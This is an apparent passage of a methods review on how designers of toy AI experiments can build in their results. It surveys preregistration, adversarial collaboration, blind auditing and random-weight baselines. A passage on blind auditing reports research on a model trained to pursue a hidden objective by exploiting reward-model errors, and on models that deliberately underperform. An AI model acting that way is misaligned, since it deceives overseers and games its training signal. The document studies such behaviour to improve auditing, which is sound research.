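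Critics doubt that the models are independent. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that models may agree only because they share an assumption. If that assumption builds in the result, ten models that share it will agree whether or not the result is true, so their agreement is no better evidence than one model's result. *The epistemic value of independent lies* argues that in most if not all cases, modellers can't defend agreement as evidence by treating their models' results as statistically independent.

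Dorrell and Whittington list several grid-cell models in which path integration leads to a single module of aligned hexagonal grids. A number of them use the disputed centre-surround target, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. Even if the rest of its design is very different, another model with this target adds little support for the hexagons compared with one built on different principles.

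Robustness analysis can also involve searching for models that give the expected result. Houkes and Vaesen had argued earlier that if a simulation of individual animals had failed to reproduce the Volterra principle, modellers would have discarded it and built a more sophisticated one. Keeping only the models that reproduce the principle guarantees that they agree.

The method is more reliable for finding out what a result depends on. Economists and philosophers who defend it distinguish substantial assumptions, which belong to the proposed explanation, from tractability assumptions, which only make a model easier to work with. If the explanation is right, the result should survive changes to the tractability assumptions and weaken when the supposed cause is removed. With grid cells, the hexagons still appeared without path integration, the supposed cause, but not when the target changed.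 In the experiments on bursty training data, the effect did depend on the supposed cause.

Most of the discoveries in the first table came from this kind of analysis, and the informative outcome was usually a failure. Houkes and colleagues likewise argue that when a modelling result disappears, researchers learn which assumption it needed.

The solution learned by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's repaired network depends on a loss exponent above 2. But it hardly changed across ten random starting points, and the network learned it again when they put the random directions back without the residual connection. They also cite work by Gibson, who trained a similar network only to report which inputs were active and found that it too learned binary codes. The codes therefore don't depend on the task of computing ReLU functions. But both networks have a single layer, so we can't tell from them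 whether codes would form in a deep one.

Robustness analysis also doesn't help with choices that nobody thinks to vary. The original compressed-computation result looked robust because it held at every level of sparsity, but all of the experiments included the residual connection.

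## Preregistration, adversarial design and other safeguards

Psychologists have already faced results that depended on how researchers ran and reported their studies. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, reports that a large replication project in 2015 found significant effects in only 36 per cent of its replications, compared with 97 per cent of the original studies. Many psychologists now preregister their studies, including their criteria for success. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results.

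### Preregistration in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried preregistration several times, but it hasn't caught on. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, the NeurIPS conference hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. According to *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, researchers submitted papers with an argument and an experimental protocol but no results, and ran the experiments only after reviewers had accepted the plan. The organisers hoped that more negative results would be published, so that other groups wouldn't unknowingly repeat them. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists 23 papers in the 2020 proceedings, and dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021) lists three for the following year.

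Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, drew up preregistration questions for different kinds of language research. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, adapted preregistration to studies of prediction, where researchers sometimes reuse test data by accident. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences and journals don't require preregistration and suggests making it compulsory.

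Researchers who use Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents record the exact version of each model, the full text of each prompt, the rules for discarding answers, and how many prompts and models they tried before settling on the plan. To show why this matters, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull an estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could make a selected result look robust by picking three models from different companies and truthfully reporting anchoring in all of them.

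Such a form would have recorded the search used to choose the width of the compressed-computation network. The network's designers mentioned the search anyway, but other researchers might not think to.

Some researchers now voluntarily preregister experiments on small networks. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied why a small language model learns a grammatical rule and later stops following it. They registered 42 predictions, of which 22 passed and 12 failed. The other eight could not be scored because a measurement or an edit to the training data had not worked properly. One failed prediction became a main finding of the paper. Li and Sreedhar had predicted that adding examples would bring back a lost rule, but it didn't, even though they could destroy a rule by changing the examples that supported it.

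*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of a two-layer transformer, argues that researchers can't quietly weaken a claim after it misses a numerical threshold they published in advance. For *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), the researchers wrote six preregistration documents and locked the test data with each one before measuring anything on that data.

Trial runs can also expose a bad scoring rule before it affects the main results. In the pilot for *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a model's ability to extract information seemed to collapse. The researchers found that the model had only changed the style of its answers, and the scoring program counted the new style as errors. They discarded the measurement and committed to a new rule before the main experiment.

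### What a fixed plan leaves open

Preregistration stops researchers from changing a test after seeing the result, but they can still choose a test that can only come out one way. Rumelhart and McClelland could have preregistered their 1986 simulation, including the verb list, and the network would still have produced the U-shaped curve as planned. The result would have been no better as evidence about children.

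In *A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a system that predicts how networks such as rivers and power grids change over time. They fixed eight research questions and the criteria for judging them before looking at the test results. They acknowledge that, for their synthetic tests, doing so limits which results they report and how they judge them, but does not "constrain the data and design space themselves".

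In one test, Wang, Chen and colleagues generated data for a power grid using a standard set of equations, and their system contained equations of the same family. Its predictions never broke Kirchhoff's current law, which requires the current flowing into each point to equal the current flowing out, while ordinary neural networks broke it in 96 to 100 per cent of cases. The researchers disclosed this circularity and described the result as a check of consistency, not of accuracy. That is the right way to report it, but the disclosure helped readers more than the preregistration did.

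In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) proposes that some abilities appear in a network only when several parts line up at once, and that having all but one of them is worth nothing. Dong tested this on a task in which the network had to determine whether the number of ones among certain bits was odd. If even one of the bits is unknown, the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so partial progress brings no reward. Dong proves that the assumption is "exact by construction" in this task. Fixing the criteria in advance can't make the result evidence about other tasks, though Dong also tested public language models. In those models, disabling one part of a circuit left a median of 17 per cent of the ability, less than would be expected if the remaining parts earned partial credit.

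### Letting a doubter design the test

A direct way to limit the designer's freedom is to let someone who expects the hypothesis to fail build the toy system or choose its settings. This could be called "adversarial toy design", but that isn't an established term, and there is no standard procedure.

Adversarial design would have caught several of the built-in results. Pinker and Prince, who had counted the verbs in children's speech, would have kept the share of regular verbs near 50 per cent throughout training. Someone who doubted the grid-cell result would have asked for place cells with plain Gaussian responses, and the hexagons would have disappeared. Adversarial design is less likely to catch something that nobody suspects, such as the wiring detail in the compressed-computation network.

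The closest established practice is adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree on an experiment and on what each result would mean. In a well-known example, the Cogitate Consortium tested two theories together (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex is central to this. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how far the parts of a system form a unified whole, and that it arises mainly towards the back of the brain.

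Leading supporters of both theories, including Stanislas Dehaene and Giulio Tononi, helped develop the predictions. Three other researchers designed the collaboration and its experimental framework, according to the Cogitate Consortium's own page on the study (2025). *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan two years before the results came out.

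The consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people using three methods. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed. Workspace theory had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared, and integrated information theory had predicted sustained synchronised activity within the back of the brain, but the researchers found neither.

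The missing burst was informative because the experiment could have detected one. The same prefrontal sites responded strongly when a picture appeared, and other parts of the brain responded when it disappeared. A toy experiment also needs evidence that it could detect the effect, since a network may fail to show one just because it trained badly.

After the collaboration, the consortium declined to declare either theory refuted, and supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the same data. Even after agreeing on a test, scientists can usually protect a theory by changing a supporting assumption, but readers can see the change by comparing the new interpretation with the recorded prediction. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same theories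 in monkeys and mice.

A skeptic can also build in a result by choosing conditions under which the effect can't occur. Both sides therefore need to approve the design and justify the range of settings.

### Investigators who don't know the answer

Researchers who test a tool on a model they built know what the tool should find, and may stop looking once it seems to have found it. Blind auditing avoids this by giving the model to people who haven't been told what was built into it.

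In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models, which score a model's answers during training, would rate highly. This included exploiting the reward models' known errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send it prompts and did not. This suggests that access matters, but with only one team in the restricted condition, the difference could also be due to that team's skill or luck.

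*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) takes the same approach to models that deliberately underperform. Blind tests help prevent wishful interpretation, but they don't make a planted behavior realistic. If narrow training has left an obvious mark inside the model, blind investigators will find it too, and the auditing tool will look better than it is.

### Checks a single team can run

Many checks don't need a second team. The quickest is to work out the expected result on paper before training anything. A few lines of algebra are enough for the superposition model and for all-or-nothing scoring. But it's easy to overlook the effect of a detail like the compressed-computation network's residual connection.

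Control conditions can reveal problems that the algebra doesn't. Training the compressed-computation network without the mixing showed that its low loss came from the mixing, and moving the shutdown to the end of the task showed that Gemini wasn't protecting itself.

It is also useful to compare against a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers tested many places without correcting for chance.

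The paper proposes running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of random copies, then

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) ÷ (B + 1)

If three of 100 copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even 20 can be enough to get below 0.05.

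The researchers tried this on BERT, an older language model. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. The probes did better than chance at every layer, but they didn't reliably beat probes trained on 100 random copies of BERT at any layer. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activity, so a probe can probably learn which words go with good reviews. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The researchers note that the other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the word patterns that enter the network. The baseline tests whether training added something, which is often what researchers want to claim.

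Random copies aren't the right comparison for every claim. They would not have exposed the grid-cell result, for example, because the hexagons did come from training. Finding their cause took a sweep over the training targets.

A sweep needs rules too, because its average depends on which settings the researchers include. Poinsot and colleagues ask researchers who test causal methods on synthetic data to disclose five choices, and the list carries over to toy networks:

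| Choice to disclose | In the superposition experiment |
|---|---|
| The set of systems studied | Networks with fewer dimensions than features and a ReLU at the output |
| The question asked of them | How many features does the network store? |
| The training data | Independent features, with values between 0 and 1 when active |
| The procedure that generates the examples | How the researchers pick rarities, importances and random starting weights |
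| The distribution this produces | How many of the tested settings have rare features, and how many have common ones |

Researchers often leave out the last two. Poinsot and colleagues re-examined RealCause, a program that generates realistic test data, and found that a single example can hide large errors. They reproduced its published error of 0.17 on a true effect of 4.02, but when they changed only the random seed, the error rose as high as 1.77.

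Probes that separate a shortcut from the intended solution are useful when a system seems to have learned the right thing. Li and Sreedhar gave their model phrases such as "Sue cried because" and checked whether it gave "she" or "he" the higher probability of coming next. "He" was more common in the training text overall, so only the rule of matching the pronoun to the name favoured "she". By step 925 of training, the model was right on 94 per cent of these items. By the end, it was right on almost none. It still scored 100 per cent on phrases like "Tom cried because", where the rule and the shortcut agree, so a test made up only of those phrases would not have shown the change.

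Moving the coin in CoinRun served the same purpose. The method's weakness is that someone has to think of the shortcut first, and a skeptic is often better placed to do that than the person who designed the training.

### Redesigning the superposition experiment

Several of these safeguards could turn the original superposition experiment into a real test of whether, under the conditions inside a language model, rare features lead a network to represent more features than it has dimensions. The researchers originally chose the rarity of the features, the loss and the readout themselves, but in the redesign a skeptic would set all three, using measurements from a language model that both sides have agreed to study.

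The calculation comes first. Suppose two very rare features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. A more general version of the original ReLU readout lets through a fraction a of any negative value, called the leak. With a leak of 0 it is a ReLU, and with a leak of 1 it is linear. When one feature is active with strength 1, the network outputs c for it and −ac for its partner, which should be zero. If the loss raises errors to the power q, packing costs

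(1 − c)^q + (ac)^q

The table gives this loss at the best value of c. Storing one feature and dropping the other gives an average loss of 0.50 in every case, so packing is better wherever the table shows a lower figure.

| Loss | ReLU (leak 0) | Leak 0.5 | Linear (leak 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error (q = 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Squared error (q = 2) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Fourth power (q = 4) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

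The features are equally rare in all nine cases, but packing wins in six, ties in two and loses in one. A supporter of packing could guarantee that it wins by insisting on a ReLU, and a doubter could make sure it fails by insisting on a linear readout and absolute error. The settings therefore have to come from measurements whose results neither side knows in advance.

The two sides would agree on the methods and publish them. The doubter would then choose a layer of the language model and measure three things:

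- **Rarity.** Count how often 100 recognisable properties, such as French text or legal citations, occur in ordinary training text.
- **Loss.** Add errors of a typical size to the layer's activity, then errors twice as large. If the harm to the model's predictions doubles, q is about 1. If it rises fourfold, q is about 2, and if it rises sixteenfold, q is about 4.
- **Readout.** Push the activity along a property's direction, then equally far the opposite way, and compare how strongly later layers respond. The ratio of the second response to the first estimates the leak.

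The toy networks would have 100 features and 20 dimensions. Using a low, a middle and a high measured value for each of the three quantities gives 27 settings. With five training runs per setting, all 135 runs would count, not just the best ones.

The plan also has to define packing. A feature could count as stored if, when it is active alone at full strength, its own output is at least half the correct value and larger in magnitude than any other output. A network would count as packing if it stored at least 25 features and its loss was at least 10 per cent lower than the loss from storing 20 perfectly and dropping the rest. Both conditions are needed because the compressed-computation network beat a similar baseline for an unrelated reason. A setting would count if at least four of its five networks packed.

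| Settings in which networks pack | Agreed interpretation |
|---|---|
| 18 or more of 27 | Supports the hypothesis |
| 10 to 17 | Undecided |
| 9 or fewer | Counts against the hypothesis |

Two extra conditions would check the experiment itself. Networks with a ReLU, trained with squared error on very rare features, should pack in more features than they have dimensions. If they don't, the training or the measure is faulty. When the features are always active, the networks should stop doing this. If either check failed, the result would be void.

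Before the measurements, each side should also write down how likely it thinks a supporting result is. Suppose a supporting result has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. Someone who initially gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.3 would raise it to 0.56 after a supporting result and lower it to 0.06 after any other result. If both sides put the probability of a supporting result at 0.95, the experiment would hardly be worth running.

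Once the measurements are in, the calculation will predict much of what the toy networks do, so the measurements are more likely than the networks to refute the hypothesis. The networks would show whether ordinary training finds the packed solutions, and whether it finds better arrangements than opposite pairs where those pairs offer no advantage. The experiment still assumes that the task is to copy every feature and that the features are independent. A supporting result would therefore show that packing is advantageous under conditions measured in a language model, but researchers would still have to examine the model itself to see whether it packs features.

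### What the safeguards cost

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the case against preregistration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One of them points out that much research starts without a hypothesis. For example, the researchers who discovered how well multilingual BERT transfers knowledge between languages could hardly have listed their findings in advance. If preregistered papers gain prestige, supervisors may steer students towards safe predictions. Publicly committing to an idea may also make researchers more attached to it, and a published plan can discourage others from pursuing the same question.

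The superposition study supports part of this objection, because a rule that allowed only preregistered experiments might have prevented the discovery of its geometric shapes. But few supporters of preregistration want such a rule. Vaccaro would let researchers explore as long as they label the work as exploratory, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical tests. A researcher can explore first, then commit to a design and repeat the important result with new random seeds or, better, with settings someone else chose.

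Another objection is that preregistration doesn't matter for AI experiments because they are so cheap that anyone can rerun them. Vaccaro quotes John Horton and colleagues, who wrote that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low costs also make it easier to search for a setting that works. For toy experiments, this is the stronger argument, since rerunning the 1986 verb list, for example, would only produce the same curve.

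For small networks, people's time is a bigger obstacle to these safeguards than computing, which is seldom a problem. Li and Sreedhar's 83 training runs took about 36 hours on a single graphics processor. *Reproducibility* reports that preregistration can lengthen projects and add stress, although researchers who have tried it generally recommend it. Adversarial designs are rare, probably in part because a doubter has to spend weeks on someone else's hypothesis and may get little credit for it.

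Søgaard and colleagues conclude that researchers should have to preregister only studies that test a hypothesis in an area where mistakes can have serious consequences, such as medical or legal software. That rule seems sensible for toy experiments too. A result that a developer intends to cite as a reason to trust a safety method should have both a registered plan and a hostile co-designer, but a first look at a strange behaviour doesn't need either.
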